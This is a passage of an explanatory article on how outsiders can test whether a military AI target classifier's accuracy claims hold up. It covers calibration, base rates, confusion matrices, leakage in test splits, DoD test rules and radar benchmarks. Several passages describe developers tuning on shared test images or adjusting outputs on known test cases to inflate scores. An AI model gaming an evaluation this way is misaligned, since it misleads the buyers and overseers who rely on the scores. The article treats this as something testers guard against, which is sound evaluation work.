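# Judging a military AI classifier from outside: how to test whether its accuracy can be trusted

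## What a black-box classifier is and what can be seen from outside

A military AI classifier is a program that assigns an input, usually an image from a camera or radar, to one of a fixed list of classes such as tank, truck or missile launcher. Armed forces want these programs because their sensors collect far more imagery than analysts can examine. Developers now build most of them by machine learning, so no person writes the rules that turn an image into a label. The people who decide whether to rely on a classifier often cannot look inside it, so they have to use black-box testing, which means judging a system only from the outputs it gives to chosen inputs.

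In a US Air Force test from 2021, an experimental target-recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, while its confidence stayed at about 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed in Air Force Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021 (Air Force Magazine, 2021), reported his remarks.

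The published account gives no accuracy figure for the good conditions, so the 90% in the headline is the program's confidence, not a measured success rate. It also omits the number of classes, which makes the 25% hard to interpret, because blind guessing among four equally common classes would also score 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the published facts don't show which change lowered the accuracy. A 2026 article in Air Force Times describes the result as 25% accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson did. Still, it is clear that accuracy fell sharply while the program's confidence barely changed, so the operator got little warning.

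### How developers train and score a classifier

Training starts with a large set of images that people have labelled. A training program runs each image through the model, compares the output with the human label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct class would score higher. It goes through the whole set many times. Standard vision models train on millions of images, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force.

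Developers hold back some labelled images to test whether the model has learned anything beyond the ones it trained on. Suppose they have 10,000 labelled images, train on 8,000 and keep 2,000 aside. If the finished model labels 1,840 of the 2,000 correctly, its held-out accuracy is 92%. The organisers of ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, were stricter. They kept the test labels from the public and had entrants send their answers to a server for marking.

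Held-out accuracy describes performance on images like the ones in the collection. The National Academies say its usefulness in operations depends on how well the collection represents deployment conditions. They call data sound if each sample is a legitimate example of the input, and complete if the samples cover everything the system may meet. Completeness is much harder. If Simpson's diagnosis was right, the missile program's data may have been sound but contained too few views from above. A held-out set drawn from the same collection would have had the same gap, so the developers' score would still have looked good.

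Most classifiers give a confidence score with the label, commonly computed from one raw score per class. If the raw scores are 4.0 for launcher, 1.4 for truck and 0.6 for tank, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each, which gives 54.6, 4.1 and 1.8. It then divides each result by their sum, 60.5, to get 0.90 for launcher, 0.07 for truck and 0.03 for tank, and reports "launcher, 90%".

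These shares add up to 100% whatever the image contains. Given a picture of a combine harvester, which belongs to none of the three classes, the classifier still divides the 100% among launcher, truck and tank, and one of them may well get a high share. Jatho and Kroll (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, that recognition systems in general will offer an answer even when none of their known patterns applies.

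Users commonly set a threshold, a minimum confidence below which the program passes the image to a human analyst. With a threshold of 0.80, the 2,000 held-out images might split into 1,500 above it, of which 1,440 are labeled correctly (96%), and 500 below it, of which 400 are labeled correctly (80%). The threshold is useful here because the analyst gets the images the program is more likely to mislabel. But if the program labels 100 near-vertical missile images with scores all close to 0.90 and gets only 25 right, none of them go to the analyst, and the operator receives 75 wrong labels. A program is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A tester has to measure this separately.

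### Radar images and the depression angle

Much of the public evidence on military classifiers comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from an aircraft or satellite by day or night and in any weather. The radar sends out pulses as it moves and records the echoes at many points along its path. A computer combines the echoes as though one very long antenna had received them, which gives far finer detail than the real antenna could. The result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, except that brightness shows the strength of the echo. Metal corners look bright, smooth ground looks dark because it reflects the pulse away, and a vehicle casts a black shadow where it blocks the beam. The standard public benchmark, MSTAR, dates from the late 1990s and consists of SAR images of ten military vehicles.

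The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks down at the target. It is near 0 degrees when the sensor looks along the ground and 90 degrees when it looks straight down. On flat ground, the length of a radar shadow is the height of the object divided by the tangent of this angle. A vehicle 2.4 metres high has a shadow of about 9 metres at 15 degrees, 2.4 metres at 45 degrees and 0.6 metres at 75 degrees. Changing the angle also changes which surfaces face the radar, and so the pattern of bright points. A model that relied on the outline of the shadow would have very little shadow to use from nearly overhead. Defense One does not name the type of sensor in Simpson's test, but moving from an oblique to a near-vertical view changes the depression angle greatly.

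### Two separate reasons why the box is black

Even the developer cannot read the rules that training produces. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) contrasts a learned system with ordinary software for automatic braking, where engineers specify the response to each radar and speed reading. The designer of a learned system makes no such explicit decisions. The rule exists only as many weights, and a developer can print them all without learning whether the label "tank" depends on the turret or on the churned mud around the tracks.

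Not being able to see how a classifier reaches its output undermines the usual way of saving effort in testing. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, compares the situation with flight testing. Aerospace engineers know which physical factors govern an aircraft, so they can test near the edges of its range and infer what happens in between. With a learned system, nobody knows whether the factors testers vary are the ones that drive the output. The study gives the example of a self-driving car trained where the edge of the road usually coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may detect the edge flawlessly in every test by using the rise alone, then drive off a cliff, where there is no rise. Researchers have tools for tracing which parts of an image influence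 a label, but at the time of the study the more ambitious ones, which try to connect features of the image to layers inside the network, took a lot of labour and had mixed success.

The other reason is commercial. Suppliers withhold the weights, the training data or the documentation, so a system that its developer understands fairly well becomes a black box to everyone else. Porter and colleagues report that the programs they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, would not let testers attach recording instruments. A contract can secure this access, and the study recommends that the US Department of Defense obtain rights to the decision software and its data. It concedes that developers have every reason to resist and that the department has usually failed to get such rights. Even a buyer with full access, though, still can't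 interpret the weights.

### What access a tester may have

Access differs from one programme to the next. For a classifier, these are the levels that matter:

- Labels only: the tester submits an image and gets back "launcher".
- Labels with scores: the reply also contains the confidence, for one class or for all of them.
- Documentation: the developer's account of how they built and tested the system, including the sensors and classes they used and the failures they know about.
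- Training data: the images and labels themselves, from which a tester can see which angles, places and seasons the collection covers.
- Weights: the trained model, which the tester can run, take apart and modify.

A tester may have some kinds of access without others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even an auditor with the weights, the training procedure and the source code typically lacks the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats documentation and data as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, alongside black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (everything in the model). It counts output probabilities as grey-box. But a confidence score that the finished product shows its operator is an ordinary output,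 so a test that uses it is still a black-box test.

The two papers mostly answer different questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an auditor needs at least the ability to query a system, because queries give concrete evidence of how that particular system behaves, whatever is inside it. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the result depends on which ones the tester tries, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Both arguments are right about a classifier. Queries show what it does with the test images, and each further level of access adds some reason to think the result extends to other images.

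Porter and colleagues consider it reasonable to test a classifier by replaying recordings from real missions through it, because it only receives images and doesn't choose what to look at. This makes it easier to test than a drone that can fly round an object it can't identify to get a better view, since no recording can capture that decision. They caution that neural networks can react to small differences in resolution or data format between sensors of the same class, so the recordings should match the system's own sensor as closely as possible.

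### What makes the military case harder

A company that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out a car with a camera. Pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get, as Defense One notes, and militaries tend to have plenty of overhead images but very few from other viewpoints. Developers fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. The shortage affects testers at least as much as developers, because every real image used for training is one fewer for an independent test.

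Military targets, unlike street signs, are also often disguised to avoid recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because "they are all still camouflaged". An opponent who learns what a classifier responds to can also design patterns specifically to mislead it. Porter and colleagues conclude that, besides testing against a fixed list of enemy tricks, testers should estimate how fast an adversary can find new ones compared with how fast the developer can counter them.

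Conditions can change between data collection and use even when no opponent interferes. The National Academies call it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of target recognition that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30%. Air Force Times took these figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report that cited Pentagon data, and they are weak evidence about the current version. The decline can also be gradual. In the experiments in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, accuracy fell smoothly as the data moved away from the training set, sometimes at a rate comparable to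 that of humans. A tester has to measure how steeply a given classifier's accuracy declines.

Finally, the military often never learns whether a label was correct. Some makers of self-driving cars record the moments when the software and the driver disagree, and use them to correct the model. In war, a vehicle that the program labels a launcher may drive away or burn, and nobody inspects it afterwards. A launcher that the program labels a truck may leave no trace in the records. Even where the data exist, they may not reach anyone who can use them. The National Academies observe that many commercial monitoring tools assume a constant, fast data connection, which most Air Force operations lack. Errors that would be found within weeks in a commercial product can therefore persist, so the test before deployment has to catch more of them.

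### What "trustworthy" means for a classifier

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its intended job well and does nothing undesirable, and the people it works with dependably use it correctly. The National Academies recommend that the Air Force adopt this framework, and they pair it with "justified confidence", which is confidence based on direct evidence from design and operational tests.

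No one can test whether a classifier works "dependably" until that word is defined with a number. Trustworthiness therefore means a justified claim about its error rates in stated operating conditions (the range of sensors, angles, terrain, weather, targets and enemy countermeasures). For example, the claim might be that with this radar, over open desert, at depression angles from 15 to 30 degrees and against launchers without camouflage nets, the program misses at most 10% of launchers and labels at most 2% of trucks as launchers. The justification is the evidence for the claim, such as a test on images the developer had never seen.

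Under this definition, what we trust is a claim about the program, so the same program can deserve trust in one setting and not in another. A claim about how well the Air Force's program detected single missiles at an oblique angle may have been justified. There was no evidence to support a similar claim for several missiles seen from above, and a confidence score of 90% was no substitute for that evidence. The definition also does not require low error rates. Porter and colleagues point out that a force can plan its operations around bad but predictable behaviour, so a classifier that reliably misses three launchers in ten may be more useful than one with a better average that nobody can vouch for outside the laboratory.

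## Stating what the classifier must get right, and where

A supplier who calls a classifier "95% accurate" has given a number, but no claim that a test could refute. If the program does badly on the buyer's images, the supplier can answer that half the vehicles stood under trees, or that the 95% applied to a different mix of targets. A refutable claim settles such points beforehand. Written out in full, and with stricter limits, the claim about launchers in open desert might read:

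> In single images this radar takes over open desert, at depression angles from 15 to 30 degrees and with the confidence threshold at 0.80, the program labels at least 90% of launchers without camouflage nets as launchers. It labels at most 0.1% of all other vehicles as launchers, whether or not their type is on its class list. The same 0.1% limit applies to buses alone. The program meets all these limits both from 15 to 22 degrees and from 22 to 30 degrees.

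The numbers are invented. Each phrase is there because, without it, the score could rise or fall with no change to the program. The buyer has to write most of the requirements. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition (the usual military name for this technology), says the buyer must set them out "in excruciating detail", since sellers will naturally describe their products in the best possible terms.

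### The errors behind one accuracy figure

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the program can give. Each cell counts how often that combination occurred. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a survey from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, treats it as one of three basic measures of target recognition, together with the probability of detection and the false-alarm rate. Here is an invented matrix for a test on 1,000 images, 250 of each class:

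| True class | Label: tank A | Label: tank B | Label: launcher | Label: bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A | 246 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tank B | 4 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
| Launcher | 1 | 0 | 240 | 9 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 31 | 219 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal and add up to 950, so the accuracy is 95%. For launchers, the table also gives three more specific rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the program reports as targets: 240 of 250, or 96%. Pentagon documents call it recall.
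- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the program reports as targets: 33 of 750, or 4.4%.
- Precision is the share of reported targets that really are targets: 240 of 273, or 88%.

Of the 33 false alarms, 31 are buses, so the program labels one bus in eight as a launcher. Suppose a second program has the same accuracy, with 950 images right, but all 50 of its errors confuse the two types of tank. If the enemy operates both types, these errors give intelligence officers a wrong count of each, but they rarely change whether the vehicle is a military target. Labelling a bus as a launcher may get its passengers killed. But the harm an error does depends on the situation. If the operator's own side drives tank B, confusing the tanks could be just as deadly.

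The score also depends on how finely the claim divides the classes. Dudgeon notes that many writers separate broad classes (tanks or trucks), types (one model of tank or another) and individual vehicles (this T-72 or that one), although their names for these levels vary. If the buyer only needs to know that a vehicle is a tank, the two tank classes can be merged. The second program's accuracy then rises to 100%, while the first program's rises only to 95.7%.

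### Why most reports of a rare target can be false

The invented test had as many launchers as buses, but real roads have fewer launchers than buses. Suppose a sensor passes over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and the program has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The program reports 95 of the 100 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. An analyst therefore receives 590 reports, of which 95 are true, so the precision is 16%.

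This program is also 95% accurate, since it labels 95 launchers and 9,405 other vehicles correctly. A program that never reported a launcher would be 99% accurate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

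The calculation works for any numbers. Let p be the share of vehicles that are targets, S the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate. Among N vehicles there are pN targets, and the program reports pSN of them. There are (1 − p)N non-targets, and it reports (1 − p)FN of those. Precision is the true reports divided by all reports, and N cancels out:

precision = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

With S at 95% and F at 5%, the result depends heavily on how common launchers are:

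| Launchers per 10,000 vehicles | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

Precision measured on a test set that is half launchers is a poor guide to precision on a road where launchers are rare. A buyer should ask for S and F, then calculate precision for a realistic p.

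The formula also shows which error rate to improve. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 16% to 17%. To reach a precision Q, the program needs

F = pS(1 − Q) / ((1 − p)Q)

For Q = 90%, p = 1% and S = 95%, F is about 0.11%. That allows roughly 10 false reports among 9,900 vehicles, compared with the 495 the program now makes. The limits in the claim at the start of this section come from the same calculation, since 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate give 90% precision when one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher.

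Suppliers sometimes use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of reports that are false. In the example, 5% of non-launchers trigger a report, but 84% of reports are false, so the claim has to define the term.

F is also an average over whatever non-targets the test contains. Suppose a fifth of the non-launchers are heavy trucks, which the program reports as launchers 21% of the time, and the rest are cars, which it reports as launchers 1% of the time. F is then 5%. On a supply route where half of the non-launchers are trucks, F rises to 11% and precision falls to 8%, even though the program and the share of launchers are the same. The claim has a separate limit for buses because an overall limit of 0.1% allows nine false alarms among 9,900 vehicles, and all nine could be buses.

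Developers can usually lower F by raising the confidence threshold, but the classifier then misses more targets. In the launcher example, a stricter threshold might reduce sensitivity to 80% and F to 0.5%, which gives 80 true reports and about 50 false ones, or 62% precision. Testers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold on a ROC curve. The curve helps a buyer choose a threshold, but the claim must then fix that threshold. Otherwise the supplier could quote the sensitivity from one setting and the false-alarm rate from another.

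Some evaluations combine precision P and sensitivity S into a single F1 score, 2PS / (P + S). The program with 16% precision and 95% sensitivity scores 0.28. A program with those two values swapped would get the same score, but it would find only 16 of the 100 launchers and raise about one false alarm. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that decision makers are rarely indifferent between such programs, and that some levels of either rate are unacceptable whatever the other one is. Setting separate minimums for precision and sensitivity avoids this problem.

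### Objects that are not on the class list

Dudgeon calls objects that are easy to mistake for targets "confusers" and notes that developers may know too little about them to model them. *Definitions and Performance Measures* counts natural features as confusers too, such as a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees, and no developer can list them all.

A classifier for launchers, trucks and tanks has no correct label for an image of a combine harvester, so its accuracy on that image is undefined. It is better to include such images in the test and count every "launcher" label as a false alarm, because harvesters will appear in real use and leaving them out would overstate the program's accuracy. "Truck" is also wrong, but the claim can treat it as harmless if the operator acts only on launchers. If the program can answer "unknown" or pass the image to an analyst, the claim should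 include a limit on how often it may do so, because a program could avoid all errors by doing this for every image, without saving any work.

The improved program produces 95 true reports and 10 false ones, a precision of 90%. If 300 harvesters drive into the area and it labels half of them as launchers, it adds 150 false reports, and precision drops to 37%. A tester who had left harvesters out of the test would still have measured 90%.

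### Images, tracks and objects

Scoring usually counts the same vehicle in two images as two targets, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*. That suits a radar that takes one image per pass, but it can mislead with video. Suppose a drone films 100 buses for 300 frames each, and the program wrongly labels 1% of the frames as showing a launcher. The errors may cover all 300 frames of one bus, or three frames of every bus. If a single frame is enough to trigger an alert, the operator gets one false alert in the first case and 100 in the second.

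A tester can instead count physical objects or tracks, where a track is a series of detections that the software links as one moving object. The claim should use the unit people act on. If an alert requires the same label in most frames of a track, the tester should score tracks by that rule. But a count of tracks can include one vehicle twice, because the software may lose the vehicle behind a building and start a new track.

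When a program searches whole landscapes, testers can't count the non-targets, because any patch of ground could set off a false alarm. They usually give false alarms per square kilometre instead. At 0.5 per square kilometre, a search of 1,000 square kilometres yields 500 false alarms. If the area holds 100 launchers and the program finds 95, precision is again 16%. A search program must also locate each target, so the tester needs a rule for how close to the true position a report must be to count as a hit, and a looser rule produces more hits.

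### The conditions and the exceptions

*Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the factors that can affect a target recogniser:

- the target, including damage and moving parts such as a raised launch tube
- the sensor, including its mode and depression angle
- the environment
- the program's own settings
- interactions between these, such as a vehicle parked against a tree line

Testers sort their images into bins by some of these conditions, such as day or night. The chapter advises defining even "day" and "night", so that testers know whether dusk counts as night.

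Every bin that matters to the mission needs its own limits, because an average over bins can hide a failure. If a program labels 97% of 900 day images correctly and 77% of 100 night images, its overall accuracy is 95%, but someone planning a night operation needs to know the 77% figure. If the claim for the US Air Force's missile program had set a separate limit for near-vertical views, the program would have failed it, even if most of the test images had come from oblique angles.

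Exceptions can change the score just as much. Scoring rules often don't count misses when the target is out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. Suppose a test has 100 launchers, 20 of them under nets, and the program finds 76 of the 80 uncovered launchers and 4 of the 20 under nets. Its sensitivity is 95% with the exception for netting and 80% without it. Reporting either figure is honest if the claim states the rule. But where most targets are camouflaged, as Ihor Matviyuk described at the Ukrainian front, a figure for uncovered targets applies to only a minority of what the program must find.

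A classifier may not perform equally well throughout its stated range of conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning models, unlike aircraft, can fail at scattered points inside the range, and that in most cases no theory predicts where. It recommends assessing average and worst-case performance separately. A limit on an error rate applies to the average over a stated mix of images, so a classifier can meet it and still fail badly at a particular angle.

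### Fixing the pass mark before the test

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's procedures for operational tests of AI systems. It requires a test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how testers will tailor further metrics to the mission. The required levels come from the process that defines what the military needs. It is right to set them before testing, because someone who sets them after seeing the results can choose levels the classifier has already met.

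There will be pressure to adjust the claim after the test. Suppose the claim requires 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and the classifier achieves 86% and 0.05%. Among 10,000 vehicles with 100 launchers, it misses 14 launchers where the claim allowed 10, but raises 5 false alarms where the claim allowed about 10. According to the guidebook, programmes can be expected to make such trades, accepting a shortfall on one requirement because the system exceeds another and the mission still succeeds. Accepting the classifier may well be sensible, but the test report should record that the original claim failed. A new claim with a sensitivity limit of, say, 85% needs to be tested on fresh images, because the tester chose that limit to fit the old ones.

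The measure, bins and exceptions should also be chosen before the test. Ten bins and four measures give 40 results, and a supplier who can choose among them afterwards will nearly always find a good one. The pass rule also has to allow for chance variation, which depends on the number of images. Checking a limit as low as 0.1% takes thousands of images.

### Comparing the program with human analysts

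Buyers often want a classifier to be "as good as a human". The Department of Defense guidebook advises caution with such requirements because they leave unclear whether the standard is the best analyst or the average one, and whether it applies to typical or worst performance. Human performance also varies widely. A comparison is still useful, since the alternative to the classifier is usually an analyst, who also makes mistakes, but it should supplement fixed error limits.

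A fair comparison between a classifier and human analysts needs the same scenes, class list and measures for both. In a 1995 report for a US Air Force laboratory, Turner called for metrics common to human operators and target-recognition systems. Even for the same scene, the images can differ. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a program may receive 120 frames per second with 14 bits per pixel, while the human viewer sees 30 frames per second with 8 bits. A test can give both identical files, which compares their skill, or give each what it would get in service, which is more relevant to the buyer's decision. The correct answers should come from records of which vehicle stood where, because a test that treats analysts' own labels as the truth can't show when the analysts are wrong.

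Jatho and Kroll object that people and classifiers are not directly comparable, because people can interpret new situations and judge why something might be a target, while a classifier only applies known patterns. They imagine a program that scores 98% on test scenarios where a trained human scores 88%, and ask whether an operator under fire could conclude that the program is also right in the case at hand. The operator can't conclude that from the scores alone. But if the situation resembles one of the tested bins, the result for that bin is relevant evidence, so the objection is more an argument for narrow claims than against comparison.

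If people will review the program's reports, the buyer should test the people and the program together, as Jatho and Kroll recommend and the Department of Defense manual requires. In the launcher example, if analysts confirm 90% of the true reports and reject 90% of the false ones, the 590 reports shrink to about 86 true and 50 false, which is 63% precision. If the analysts are rushed and accept 95% of true and false reports alike, precision stays at 16%. The second case is a real possibility. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In either case, analysts who see only the program's reports can't recover the five launchers it missed.

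A good test measures analysts alone, the program alone, and analysts with the program, all on the same scenes. It uses several analysts, gives them realistic time limits, and never shows anyone the same scene twice, since they might remember it.

### The published figures for Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone video. Its best-known accuracy figures are still those Bloomberg published in 2024, about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and that its success rate fell elsewhere.

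The 24-point gap suggests that the analysts did clearly better, but it is hard to say what the test measured. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, so the 60% could be a sensitivity or an overall accuracy. Accounts of the same figures also disagree about what was being identified. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry*, which takes the figures from the Kyiv Independent, applies them to identifying a tank and gives 30% in snow. Air Force Times applies them to objects in general and gives less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

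Earlier figures for Maven are no easier to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, put its accuracy at about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong in the early deployment in Somalia. These figures can both be true, because a program that detects 80% of targets and wrongly flags 20% of other objects is 80% accurate however common targets are, but most of its detections are wrong whenever fewer than one object in five is a target.

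Outsiders have little official material to check these numbers against. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leaves out the details of the Maven Smart System because the system is in operational use. The 60% figure is also old. Kraus writes that Maven's software reportedly supported the US war against Iran in the first half of 2026, about two years after Bloomberg published the figure.

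## Building an independent test set that is large enough

Testing the launcher claim requires an independent test set, meaning images that the developer has never seen and that don't appear in the data used to build the program. The set also has to be large, because a program that labels 0.5% of buses as launchers, five times the 0.1% limit, still has a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 buses.

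### How a test set can flatter a classifier

A drone that films at 30 frames per second takes 30 nearly identical pictures of a truck every second. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 70% of the frames to training and 30% to testing. For 91% of the test frames, at least one of the two neighbouring frames is in the training set (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). A program that stored the training images and copied the label of the closest match would score almost 100%, but might still fail on a new truck. This problem is called leakage, and it occurs when information about the test answers reaches the program during training.

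A test set isn't fully independent if its images come from the same sites as the training images, even when no two images look alike. If the developer took every launcher photo at one base, the program can learn to recognize that base's soil instead of the launcher, and a test at the same base won't reveal the mistake.

A program's measured accuracy can also be too high if the people who label the test images see its suggestions first. Suppose the program is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the labellers correct 60 of those errors but accept the other 40. The answer key then contains the 40 errors, so the program appears to be 94% accurate when it is 90% accurate. Labellers should work without seeing any output from the program, or from an earlier version of it, which probably makes many of the same mistakes.

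A developer can also make a good test less reliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose 20 versions of a program all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tries each on the same 400 images. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average, even though it is no better than the rest. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect. But a developer who sees which images the program got wrong can inflate the score further by adjusting the program to those images. Keeping the labels secret, as ImageNet's organisers did, only partly solves the problem, because the developer can still use the scores to choose which version to keep. A tester can limit the number of attempts, return only "pass" or "fail", and hold back some images for a final test that runs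 once.

### The four datasets in DoD Manual 5000.101

The Pentagon's procedures for operational tests of AI, DoD Manual 5000.101, separate four kinds of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and choosing training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | Yes, shared with the testers |
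| Independent test | Estimating performance in operations | No |

Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and test data may too. Developers and testers share the test dataset so that both evaluate the model in the same way. This helps them compare versions, but it also means developers could repeatedly tune the model on the test data, as described above.

The independent test dataset avoids this because the testing organisations withhold it. They build it from existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and it has to represent real operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It includes both examples similar to the training data and unfamiliar ones, to show how the model performs when conditions change. The two groups need separate results, as day and night images do.

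The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three. A random split of video frames would satisfy this rule, even though it could put nearly identical frames, taken a thirtieth of a second apart, in both the training and test sets. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data. Testers need the training data to do this, and the manual makes programme managers responsible for giving them access. If a supplier refuses to share the data, testers can collect their own images after the developer has finished training, at sites the developer couldn't enter.

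The manual sets no minimum number of images. It states that the independent set should grow over time and cover the operational conditions "with statistical significance", so testers have to calculate how many images they need. The manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, such as the classifiers described here, and excludes generative AI.

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and was still in force in July 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), shows it with its original date and no amendments, and includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July. It has since become harder to see how the rules work in practice. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported on 31 August that the office behind the manual, the Director of Operational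 Test and Evaluation, had removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon has also cut the office, saying this will save money.

### How MSTAR was collected and split

Sandia National Laboratories collected the MSTAR radar images in September 1995 and November 1996, according to *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023). The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the work. An airborne radar imaged vehicles from nearly every direction around them. In the standard experiment, developers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now reach about 99% accuracy on this test.

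The two halves of this split are very similar, even though the split isn't random. A vehicle 2.4 metres high casts a shadow 7.9 metres long at 17 degrees and 9.0 metres long at 15 degrees. Each class has at least 232 training images, or about one for every 1.6 degrees of azimuth, so a typical test image has a training image taken within about a degree of the same direction. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), both halves also show exactly the same vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same positions on the ground.

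Only the BMP-2 and T-72 classes have more than one vehicle, with three variants each, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026). *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists the vehicles' serial numbers, and every T-62 image in both the training and test sets, for example, shows vehicle A51. The 3,203 test images therefore show only 14 vehicles, all of which are also in the training set. A score of 99% is good evidence that a program can recognise those 14 vehicles from a slightly different angle, but weak evidence that it can recognise another T-62 in another field.

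### The two splits of ATRNet-STAR

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, set out to replace MSTAR with a larger and more varied collection. They had a company record 40 types of civilian vehicle by flying a radar-carrying drone around them, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The five scenes were a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, but only 11 of the vehicle types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil. The radar used two frequency bands and recorded four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the outgoing and returning waves vibrate. Most flights took place between 8 pm and 2 am, in light wind and without rain.

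Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the dataset's published total of 194,324 images counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Without the duplicates, there are 97,375 images. These come from about 24,000 separate looks at a vehicle, counting the two bands separately, because each look produces four images, one per polarisation.

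One of the official splits randomly assigns 68,091 of the 97,375 images to training and 29,284 to testing. If each image was assigned separately, as the description suggests, about 97% of the test images have at least one of the other three polarisations of the same look in the training set (1 − 0.3³). Images of one vehicle from neighbouring azimuths will also end up in both sets. Shaya calls such images near-duplicates and avoids making new random splits for this reason.

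Another official split divides the images by scene. Developers train on 19,584 images from the sandstone and bare soil, then test on 77,791 from the city, factory and woodland. Liu and colleagues tried ten networks on both splits. The best accuracy was 96.4% on the random split and 33.6% on the scene split. One network, ConvNeXt, fell from 96.0% to 16.5%, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing.

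The scene split has less than a third as much training data, which could explain part of the fall. Shaya controlled for this by training a ConvNeXt on the two simple scenes. It scored 96.8% on images held back from those scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Leakage explains only part of the 74-point gap. Buildings and trees hide and distort vehicles, so the new scenes are harder, and the backgrounds the network had learned no longer helped. Whatever the causes, a buyer who plans to use a program in new places should care more about the 22.8%.

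### What to keep apart

A split should reproduce the differences between development and use. For most military classifiers, this means that no site, day, vehicle or individual sensor should appear in both the development data and the test:

- Site: images from one place share its soil, buildings and vegetation.
- Day: images from one day share the weather, the moisture in the ground and often the exact spot where each vehicle stood.
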